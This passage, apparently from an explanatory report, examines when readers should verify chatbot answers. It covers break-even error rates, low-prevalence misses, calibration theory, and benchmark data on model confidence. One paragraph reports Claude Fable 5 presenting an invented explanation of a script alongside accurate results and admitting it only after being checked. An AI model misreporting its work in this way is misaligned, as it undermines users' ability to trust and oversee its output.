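| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether or not it was right. Sources alone helped both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer had an inconsistent explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. But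 only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they spent about a minute longer on the question. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. They were therefore still wrong nearly two thirds of the time after clicking, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. People chose whether to click, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

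Participants also rejected between 20% and 33% of Theta's correct answers. These figures don't measure f, because rejections were most common when people had neither sources nor an explanation and so had nothing to check. People who clicked on a source rejected 18% of correct answers, while those who ignored the sources rejected 25%. This suggests that checking has a benefit the break-even rule leaves out. The rule assumes that a reader who skips the check will use the answer, but a sceptical reader may reject it, and a check can persuade her to use a correct answer.

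Theta's low accuracy and the deliberately hard questions probably made these numbers worse than they would be with a current chatbot. But people also override good advice from reliable systems. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on automated diagnosis generally finds that people depend more on a system as it gets more reliable, but their dependence increases less than the improvement warrants.

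Warning people that an answer might be wrong lowers their trust less than giving them a way to check it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. The assistant gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and some had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Since the assistant was always wrong, the study can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt correct answers.

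An easier check is worth doing at a lower error rate. If a link to the right passage cuts the check in the running example from two minutes to 30 seconds, the break-even rate with an hour at stake falls from 7.3% to about 4%. Someone whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time should therefore check the answer only if it comes with the link. Leaving the same answer unchecked can be appropriate reliance in one app and overreliance in another, even though the chatbot is equally accurate in both. The link helps only if it leads to something that could expose the error. Citations that nobody could use to find a mistake make the answer look better without increasing s.

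### Missing errors because they are rare

So far, we have assumed that the catch rate stays the same however common errors are. Research on visual search suggests that it falls as errors become rarer. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If readers of AI answers behaved the same way, cutting a chatbot's error rate from 50% to 1% would make errors 50 times rarer but missed errors only about 12 times rarer.

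Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than radiologists who viewed the 100 cases together, with cancer in half of them.

Some of this decline may be reasonable. In Lijo's search model, a reader should spend less time on each answer as errors become rarer, and will then miss a larger share of them. But people also get into the habit of saying "nothing here" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell when people could correct a hasty response. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* is about another remedy, mixing in known targets and telling people whether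 they found them. A company that reviews many AI drafts could do this by planting errors in some of them.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. In one condition, 10% of items were targets. Individuals missed more than half of these targets, and pooling more judgments did not lower the miss rate because most of the group had made the same mistake. False alarms increased as targets became more common, which suggests that f may be higher when a reader expects many errors.

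All of these studies involve searching for targets or labelling, and reading a chatbot's answer may work differently. For instance, if the answer leaves out a travel document the reader needs, the reader has nothing on the screen to spot.

### A cheap check first

A reader can start with an easy check and do a more demanding one only if the first leaves her unsure. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when this is best. Their easy check gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. If the score is calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one, and do the more demanding check on those in between.

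Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and always finds any error, which then takes five minutes to fix. A missed error would waste an hour, and discarding the answer and starting again would take 14 minutes. If the reader is more than about 82% sure after a quick look that the answer is right, she should accept it, because the expected time lost to an error is less than the expected time to check the answer and fix any error. If she is less than 20% sure, she should start again, because she would probably have to fix the answer after checking it, and that would take more than 14 minutes on average. Between those figures, she should do the thorough check.

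To be useful, the quick check needs to be sharp as well as calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues use *sharpness* to mean that scores are close to 0 or 1 often enough to settle many cases. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a calibrated check could give every answer the same score.

One test of an algorithm based on this idea used Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit can ruin everything after it. With a demanding check at every step, an AI model solved 44.2% of puzzles, using 5.32 of these checks per puzzle. With only a light check, it solved 33.6%. The two-stage method solved 43.1% with 2.87 demanding checks per puzzle, 46% fewer than checking every step. On the hardest maths problems, where the light check's scores were less decisive, the two-stage method reached 60% accuracy with two demanding checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks.

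The algorithm also runs the high-effort check on a small random share of the answers that the low-effort check has confidently accepted or rejected. Without this sample, it could not detect when the low-effort check had started to let errors through. The algorithm's guarantees hold only for the average over all answers, not for each topic separately.

### Who can afford to check

The time and money a check takes depend on who is doing it. Someone at a university may open a journal article in seconds, while someone without a subscription hits a paywall. *Alignment Debt* cites earlier research showing that unreliable connections, expensive mobile data and a lack of local reference works make it harder to verify AI answers. In its survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, about 29% complained that AI tools needed a stronger internet signal.

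Among users with connection or loading problems, 80.7% said they checked AI answers against other sources, compared with 87.2% of users without them. The difference is in the direction the break-even rule predicts, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The survey didn't measure how long checks took or what they cost. Most respondents were young, well-educated people who used AI every day, so people with worse access may check less.

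Suppose two people use a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, with an hour at stake and an f of 2%. One can do the usual check in two minutes. The other has a slow connection and needs six minutes, which raises her break-even rate from 7.3% to about 16%. The first person should check, losing an average of 4.8 minutes per answer, including the time spent checking, while the second should skip the check and lose an average of six minutes. The second person isn't overrelying on the chatbot, given her situation, but she still ends up with more errors than the first.

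Her chatbot may also be wrong more often, because models learn from relatively little text about many African countries. A higher error rate makes checking more valuable for her, even though it is also harder. A developer could help by showing the relevant passage from a real source inside the answer, so that she doesn't have to load another page. If that cut her check to two minutes, checking would be worthwhile.

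## What stated confidence must tell the reader

However long a check takes, a reader needs an estimate of the error rate p to compare with the break-even rate p*. If a chatbot reports 98% confidence, the obvious estimate is 2%. If the chatbot is well calibrated and the reader knows nothing else about the answer, she can't do better than to check whenever that estimate is above p*. This is the best argument for the view that skipping a check is a mistake only if the chatbot's confidence is miscalibrated.

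### Why acting on calibrated confidence is optimal

The proof takes a few lines. Consider all the answers with the same stated confidence c, and suppose that k, s, L and R are the same for each of them. A reader who knows only c can't tell these answers apart, so she can only choose what share of them to check. Because the chatbot is calibrated, a share 1 − c of them is wrong. Each check therefore saves her, on average,

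(1 − c) · s · (L − R) − k

If 1 − c is above p*, this is positive and she should check all of these answers. If 1 − c is below p*, it is negative and she should check none of them. The same holds for every value of c, so no other policy that uses only c can lose her less time overall. In the running example, with an hour at stake and a check that spoils nothing, p* is 4.5%, so she should check every answer with a stated confidence below about 95.5%.

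Doctors have long used a rule of this kind, treating a patient if the predicted risk of disease is above a threshold set by the benefits and harms of treatment. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) trace the rule to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) draws on *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) to prove the result for any set of possible actions.

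Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, describe calibration as offering "no surprises" and "no regrets" to a reader who takes stated confidence at face value. Her average loss is what she would calculate from the stated confidence, and no other way of responding to the same numbers would have lowered it. They credit Foster and Vohra with showing the converse, that for any miscalibrated source of predictions there is some decision in which people would do better not to take the numbers at face value, though a particular reader may never face that decision.

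The proof compares only policies that use c. It doesn't show that c is informative, or that a reader who has information beyond c should ignore that information.

### The same confidence on every answer

A chatbot that always says it is "90% sure" and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated but has no discrimination, as the table of invented chatbots showed.

With an hour at stake, the reader of such a chatbot should check every answer. Over 100 answers, she spends 200 minutes on checks, finds eight of the ten errors, and loses 360 minutes in all. Suppose another chatbot is also right 90% of the time, but labels 80 answers "99% sure" and the other 20 "54% sure", and is calibrated at both levels. Its reader checks only the 20 answers labeled "54% sure" and loses about 235 minutes in all. She misses slightly more errors on average (2.6 instead of two) but does 80 fewer checks.

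Even the second chatbot is far from ideal, because some of its "54% sure" answers are right and she checks them unnecessarily. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes this point with the example of someone who wants to carry an umbrella on every rainy day and on no dry day. That person needs a forecast that separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, which calibration doesn't provide.

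The first chatbot's reader is right to check every answer, since she can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. If a missed error would waste only ten minutes of her time, she would be equally right to check none. Calibration lets her choose sensibly between these two policies, but she could do better with a chatbot whose stated confidence more clearly separated right answers from wrong ones.

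### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a chatbot marks 1,000 answers "95% sure", 900 of them to general questions and 100 to specialist ones. It gets 18 of the general answers and 32 of the specialist answers wrong. That makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, so the chatbot is calibrated at 95%, but its error rate is 2% on general questions and 32% on specialist ones.

The table shows the total minutes lost under three policies, using the same two-minute check.

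| Loss from a missed error | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only specialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,060 |
| 60 minutes | 3,000 | 2,800 | 1,792 |

With half an hour at stake, p* is 10%, so a reader who goes by the stated 5% risk checks nothing. With an hour at stake, p* is 4.5%, so she checks everything. In both cases she would lose less time by checking only the specialist answers. She can tell which of her questions are specialist, so if she has reason to think the chatbot is weaker on those, she makes a mistake if she skips the checks just because its stated confidence is 95%. If she has no such reason, going by the 95% is still the best she can do.

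Hidden groups of answers matter only if p*, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile, lies between the groups' error rates. If a missed error would lose the reader ten minutes, she should leave both kinds of answer unchecked. If it would lose her 1,000 minutes, she should check both.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out how much a decision maker can lose in this way. They measure how much the true error rate varies among answers with the same stated confidence. Call this variance V, and let d be the distance between the average error rate and p*. In the notation used here, the average loss per answer from not telling the groups apart is at most

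½ · s · (L − R) · (√(V + d²) − d)

In the example, V is 0.0081. With an hour at stake, the upper limit is about 1.9 minutes per answer, and the reader loses 1.0. With half an hour at stake, the limit is 0.53 minutes, and she loses 0.44. For a given L, the limit is highest when d is zero, so a reader could gain most from knowing more about the question when the stated confidence puts her right at the break-even rate, even though she might think it hardly matters what she does there.

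Hidden groups also occur in practice. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They computed its confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. Confidence was close to accuracy overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but it was badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A score that looked fine on average would have misled a user asking about Chinese historians. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that calibration differs systematically between English and other languages across eight model families.

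One remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many chosen groups as well as overall. Choosing the groups is difficult. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) examined answers about computer security with 70% to 80% confidence after a correction for topic. Some were still overconfident and others underconfident, and the model's written reasoning helped separate them. The method also needs a set of representative questions with known answers, which an ordinary reader doesn't have.

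### What the reader knows and the model doesn't

A reader often has an opinion about an answer before she looks at the chatbot's stated confidence. Suppose she reads 400 answers and notes whether she doubts each one. The stated confidence is 80% for half of the answers and 95% for the rest.

| Reader's first impression | Chatbot "80% sure" | Chatbot "95% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 of 100 wrong | 8 of 20 wrong |
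| Plausible | 20 of 100 wrong | 2 of 180 wrong |

The chatbot is calibrated, and its answers are wrong 20% of the time at the lower confidence and 5% at the higher. Her impressions are informative too, since 23% of the answers she doubts are wrong, compared with 8% of those she finds plausible. But among the answers she doubts, those given with higher confidence are wrong twice as often as those given with lower confidence. This could happen if the chatbot is surest about long-standing rules and she has heard that some of them recently changed.

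If a missed error would lose her 15 minutes, p* is 25%. Going by the chatbot's confidence alone, she would check nothing. The best policy is to check only the 20 answers that she doubts but the chatbot marks "95% sure", which saves her 24 minutes. This policy is odd because it skips the doubtful answers that the chatbot is less sure of. If she checks all the answers she doubts, she wastes 40 minutes on those marked "80% sure" and ends up worse off than if she checked nothing.

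In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, made by someone who has her own confidence as well as the AI's. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when either confidence rises. They prove that in infinitely many cases, every policy that meets this assumption is worse than the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a good guide on average.

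A reader who had seen the table would be rational to follow the odd policy. But she would first have to discover it, and few people would think to treat an AI's higher confidence as a warning. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about policies that people are likely to find.

The problem disappears if the two confidences satisfy a condition the paper calls *human-alignment*: whenever the reader and the model are both at least as confident about one group of answers as about another, the first group must be right at least as often. The table breaks this condition, because her doubt is the same in both columns of the top row but accuracy falls from 80% to 60% as the chatbot's confidence rises. When the condition holds, at least one of the best possible policies never reacts in this odd way. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and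 Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that the best policy is then to accept an answer if the model's confidence is above a cut-off that depends on the reader's own confidence.

Multicalibration guarantees alignment if answers are grouped by the reader's own confidence in them. Among the answers she doubts, those marked "80% sure" must then be right 80% of the time and those marked "95% sure" 95% of the time, and the same must hold among those she finds plausible. Accuracy therefore rises with the model's confidence, whatever she thinks of the answer. If accuracy can differ from stated confidence by up to α/2 at each level within a group, answers with higher stated confidence can be less accurate than those with lower stated confidence by at most α.

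In the example, a multicalibrated chatbot would mark the 20 doubtful answers "60% sure" instead of "95% sure", and the 180 plausible ones "99% sure". The reader could then rely on the number alone, because it would already reflect her doubts. But the chatbot would need her opinion of each answer before stating its confidence, and chatbots don't normally collect that.

The evidence that alignment helps people is promising but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People predicted better with AI advice on every task, but they beat the AI alone only when identifying cities in photographs, where alignment was nearly perfect. The tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not be the reason.

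*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, and the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with people's own by biasing which cards participants saw. Participants who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups. Recalibrating the AI using people's own confidence improved the poorly aligned group's final guesses by only about two points.

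### Correcting for known overconfidence

Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time when it says it is "98% sure." A reader who believes the 98% loses time. If she knows the true figure, she can use 15% as her estimate of p and make the same decisions as if the chatbot had said "85% sure." The optimality proof still holds because it depends on the share of wrong answers at each level of confidence, not on the number the chatbot attaches to that level. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. After enough forecasts, people can learn that "40%" means 20%, but they may not do this in everyday use of a chatbot.

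The correction is easiest when higher confidence still means higher accuracy. Suppose a chatbot's "99% sure" answers are right 97% of the time, its "98% sure" answers 85% and its "90% sure" answers 60%. With an hour at stake, the reader can raise her cut-off for skipping a check from 95.5% to 99% instead of converting every number. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the cut-off removes the whole loss from miscalibration, as long as accuracy never falls when confidence rises. If the chatbot's "99% sure" answers were wrong more often than its "98% sure" ones, no single cut-off would work, and she would have to remember how accurate the answers were at each confidence level.

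For many decisions she doesn't even need a correction, because believing a wrong number does harm only if p* lies between the believed and true error rates, as in the earlier example with an hour at stake. In the notation used here, a formula from Perez-Lebel and colleagues then puts the average loss at

s · (L − R) · |p − p*|

where p is the true error rate. For the "98% sure" chatbot, this gives 44 × (0.15 − 0.045), the same 4.6 minutes per answer as before.

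Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tested six models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Standard measures of calibration error predicted poorly how much recalibration improved decisions, while an estimate based on this formula predicted it well. Halving a model's calibration error may therefore do little for readers if most of the improvement is far from their break-even rates.

A single reader may also need less than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* proposes a weaker condition called *decision calibration*. For a reader deciding whether to check each answer, it requires only that average stated confidence match accuracy among the answers she checks, and separately among those she skips. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that, under this condition, taking stated confidence at face value protects her best against the worst case the condition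 allows.

A reader often suspects that a chatbot is miscalibrated without knowing by how much or in which direction. Rothblum and Yona suggest choosing the cut-off that limits the largest possible regret. To apply their idea to a single level of confidence, suppose the chatbot is "98% sure", but the reader thinks the number could be up to ten percentage points too high or too low. The true error rate is then between zero and 12%. With an hour at stake, skipping the check could lose her up to 3.3 minutes per answer on average, while an unnecessary check wastes at most two. She should therefore check, although she would skip the check if she trusted the 98%. An error rate can't fall below zero, so when p* is low, the true rate can be further above her estimate than below it.

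### When there is nothing left to correct

Readers can correct a chatbot's stated confidence only if it gives different numbers to answers with different error rates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that adding the same amount to every confidence score doesn't change how the answers rank. But confidence can't go above 100%, so if a chatbot adds 20 points to every score, 82%, 90% and 99% all become 100%, and readers can't recover the original numbers.

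*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with three to nine billion parameters, when asked only for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right. It adds that researchers could partly separate right from wrong answers by examining the models' internal states, so the models held some information about correctness that didn't reach the reader. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends testing whether a model's stated confidence carries any information before trying to calibrate it. A model that fails the test may pass if researchers ask for its confidence in a different way.

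If a chatbot is "100% sure" of every answer and 80% of them are right, a reader can learn at most that "100%" means 80%. Like the reader whose chatbot was always "90% sure", she needs something else to decide which answers to check, and the error rate for the type of question is often the most useful guide. A reader who knows that 2% of general answers and 32% of specialist answers are wrong can choose well between them without looking at the stated confidence. If ChatGPT answers nearly every question about entry rules as flatly as it answered Caldass, she could learn almost nothing about her own risk from its confidence, and she needed to know how often such answers leave out a required document.

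Calibration alone therefore doesn't determine whether skipping a check is a mistake. A reader who knows that a chatbot is weak on specialist questions should check its specialist answers when an error would lose her half an hour, even if its "95% sure" is perfectly calibrated overall. But if an error would lose her only ten minutes, she can reasonably skip a two-minute check even when the chatbot is "98% sure" and right only 85% of the time.

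## How closely models' confidence follows their accuracy

Researchers often use "confidence" to mean the number a chatbot gives when asked how sure it is, wording such as "definitely", or the plain statement that most users see, such as "no". A model can be badly overconfident in one of these and reasonable in another.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) compared how a small model, Qwen3-4B, expressed confidence in words and in numbers. They gave it 300 short puzzles, adapted from a study by Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, that couldn't be solved from the information given. In one, the question is whether a pencil is in the blue box when we know only that it isn't in the white one and could also be in a red one. The model wrongly expressed certainty ("is" instead of "might be") in 14% of the puzzles when it answered in words, and in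 27% when its instructions allowed "I don't know". When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of them. These percentages may not apply to leading chatbots, because the model is small and ran without step-by-step reasoning. But they show that testing a model's numerical ratings is no substitute for testing its wording.

### Numbers on short questions

Most measurements of confidence use numbers, which are easy to compare with accuracy. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The questions covered moving objects, multi-step calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

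The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer marked "90% sure" adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

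ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing among the four options and always saying "25% sure". This comparison is a little unfair to the models. If a model is right 67% of the time and always says "67% sure", it is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.22, because outcomes are harder to predict at 67% than at 25%. It makes more sense to compare each model with a constant number equal to its own accuracy. Twelve of the 15 models beat that constant, so their confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.103 when the constant would have scored 0.182. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

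Calibration also varied a lot. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about seven percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give a confidence of 25%, even though their guesses were right more often than that.

Newer Claude models had better Brier scores, which fell from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, though part of this came from higher accuracy. Calibration clearly improved only with Opus 4.6, as Opus 4.5 had a slightly larger calibration gap than Opus 4.1. Google's models don't show the same trend. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than both Gemini 2.5 models but did worse.

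### Numbers on longer tasks

Someone using a chatbot at work may need it to find and combine several facts from many documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 such questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance files. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

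With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those 97 averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The table shows the results for the whole collection, excluding a few answers that had no confidence figure.

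| Model | Answers marked 90–100% | Average confidence of those answers | Accuracy of those answers | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 103 of 114 | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1 of 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 101 of 123 | 97.4% | 78.2% | 12 of 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 23 of 37 |
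| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 85 of 122 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 21 of 37 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 76 of 123 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 20 of 47 |

On their most confident answers, the first three models were overconfident by 17 to 19 points, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were close to calibrated, and Fable 5 was in between. Qwen3.8-Max gave 32 wrong answers, 27 of them with confidence below 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 26 wrong answers, only four of them with confidence below 90%, so someone who checked only its answers below 90% would miss the other 22.

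The exact gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 of the nearly 1,470 grades from wrong to right. Sánchez also found that two questions were faulty and that a third question was graded on a detail it didn't ask for, which favoured the models that happened to include it. In the original grading, the models had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers with the whole collection. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that confident errors remain common under every grading, but that their exact share is unreliable. Sánchez works at a company, Toryx, and plans to test source-linked evidence systems next, and so has a stake in the argument that people should rely on traceable evidence instead of confidence.

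Calibration on one task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost perfectly calibrated in a separate quiz about reading charts, with average confidence of 97.9% and accuracy of 97.1%. But it was also about 98% confident on the document questions, where its accuracy was 83% with the relevant files and 79% with all of them. Fable 5's average confidence stayed between 88% and 92% throughout, while its accuracy fell from 97% on the charts, where it was underconfident, to 78% with the whole document collection, where it was overconfident. Its confidence separated right from wrong document answers fairly well, but a reader couldn't have learned from it that the documents were harder than the charts.

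Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on the short questions, but about a fifth of the document answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied a much harder task. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then forecast its chance of success on each and tried to solve them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or not well defined.

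| Forecast chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 open conjectures, with proofs checked in the programming language Lean, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

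The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, counting ties as half. Random forecasts would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model scored 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those that had high forecasts, even though the forecasts were far too high.

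Some of the overconfidence probably comes from how the researchers got the list. If a model's estimates contain random errors, asking for problems that it rates above 50% will pick out many that it overrates. The study can't show how much of the gap this explains, because it has no forecasts below 50%. The ranking result is also shaky, because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

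These numbers were also forecasts of success, not measures of confidence in a finished answer. By the end of the project, 75 of the original 100 problems were still open, and the model's records listed only partial progress on them. A model can greatly overestimate its chances of solving a problem and still recognise afterwards, when other copies of it review the work, that it hasn't solved it.

### Certainty in words and plain answers

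In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to add an expression such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". People then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

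About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it didn't. The Llama models showed no significant difference, so readers couldn't use their wording to judge which answers to doubt.

How confident GPT-4o sounded also depended on the language. It used strong expressions in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, while most of its Japanese answers contained weak expressions. This roughly follows how people speak those languages. About 18% of the strongly worded Mandarin answers were wrong, compared with 11% of the English ones. Part of that gap reflects lower overall accuracy, since GPT-4o got 76% of the questions right in Mandarin and 81% in English. A reader who learned from English conversations how much to trust "definitely"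 would trust the Mandarin equivalent too much.

The three models date from 2024, and the prompts pushed them to express certainty. Rathi and colleagues note that earlier work found models rarely do so unless asked. This limits what a reader can learn from an unhedged answer, because when a chatbot rarely hedges, its unhedged answers are wrong about as often as its answers overall for that kind of question. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges only five. Even if all five hedged answers are wrong, five of the 95 unhedged ones are wrong as well, or 5.3%. If the hedges have nothing to do with accuracy, about 10% of the unhedged answers are wrong.

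Sánchez describes an exchange in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results and an invented explanation of what one of the project's scripts did, all in the same tone. The model admitted the invention only after Sánchez checked the files. One incident can't show how often this happens.

For newer models, the developers' own reports contain more about errors than about confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI warns that these are unusually difficult cases, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives results for factual questions that the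 model had to answer from memory. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 0.57, so at most about 21% of the answers it attempted were wrong, and fewer if it often declined to answer.

Neither card's section on factual errors compares stated confidence with accuracy. The results suggest that a plain answer from Astra is less likely to be wrong than one from its predecessor, but they don't show whether a stated confidence such as "98% sure" is any more accurate than before.

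### Why models sound too sure

Training on human preferences may teach models to sound certain whether or not they are likely to be right. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people like certain-sounding answers and can't always tell which answer is right, they will sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Rathi and colleagues attribute this explanation to a 2023 paper by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto. That paper also suggests that the text models learn from may contribute, because people in online forums often hedge when they answer questions, so a confident tone in that text isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer.

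Some evidence supports the first explanation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human preferences distorts a model's internal probabilities. But such training doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident. Anthropic also uses people's preferences to improve its models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on the short questions.

Another explanation is that tests reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI also makes this argument and proposes penalising wrong answers and telling models how confident they should be before they answer.

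The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with probability q of being right expects to gain q − c · (1 − q) by answering, which is positive when

q > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a test gives a model one point for a right answer and zero for declining to answer. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. For the model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer would have to lose nine points.

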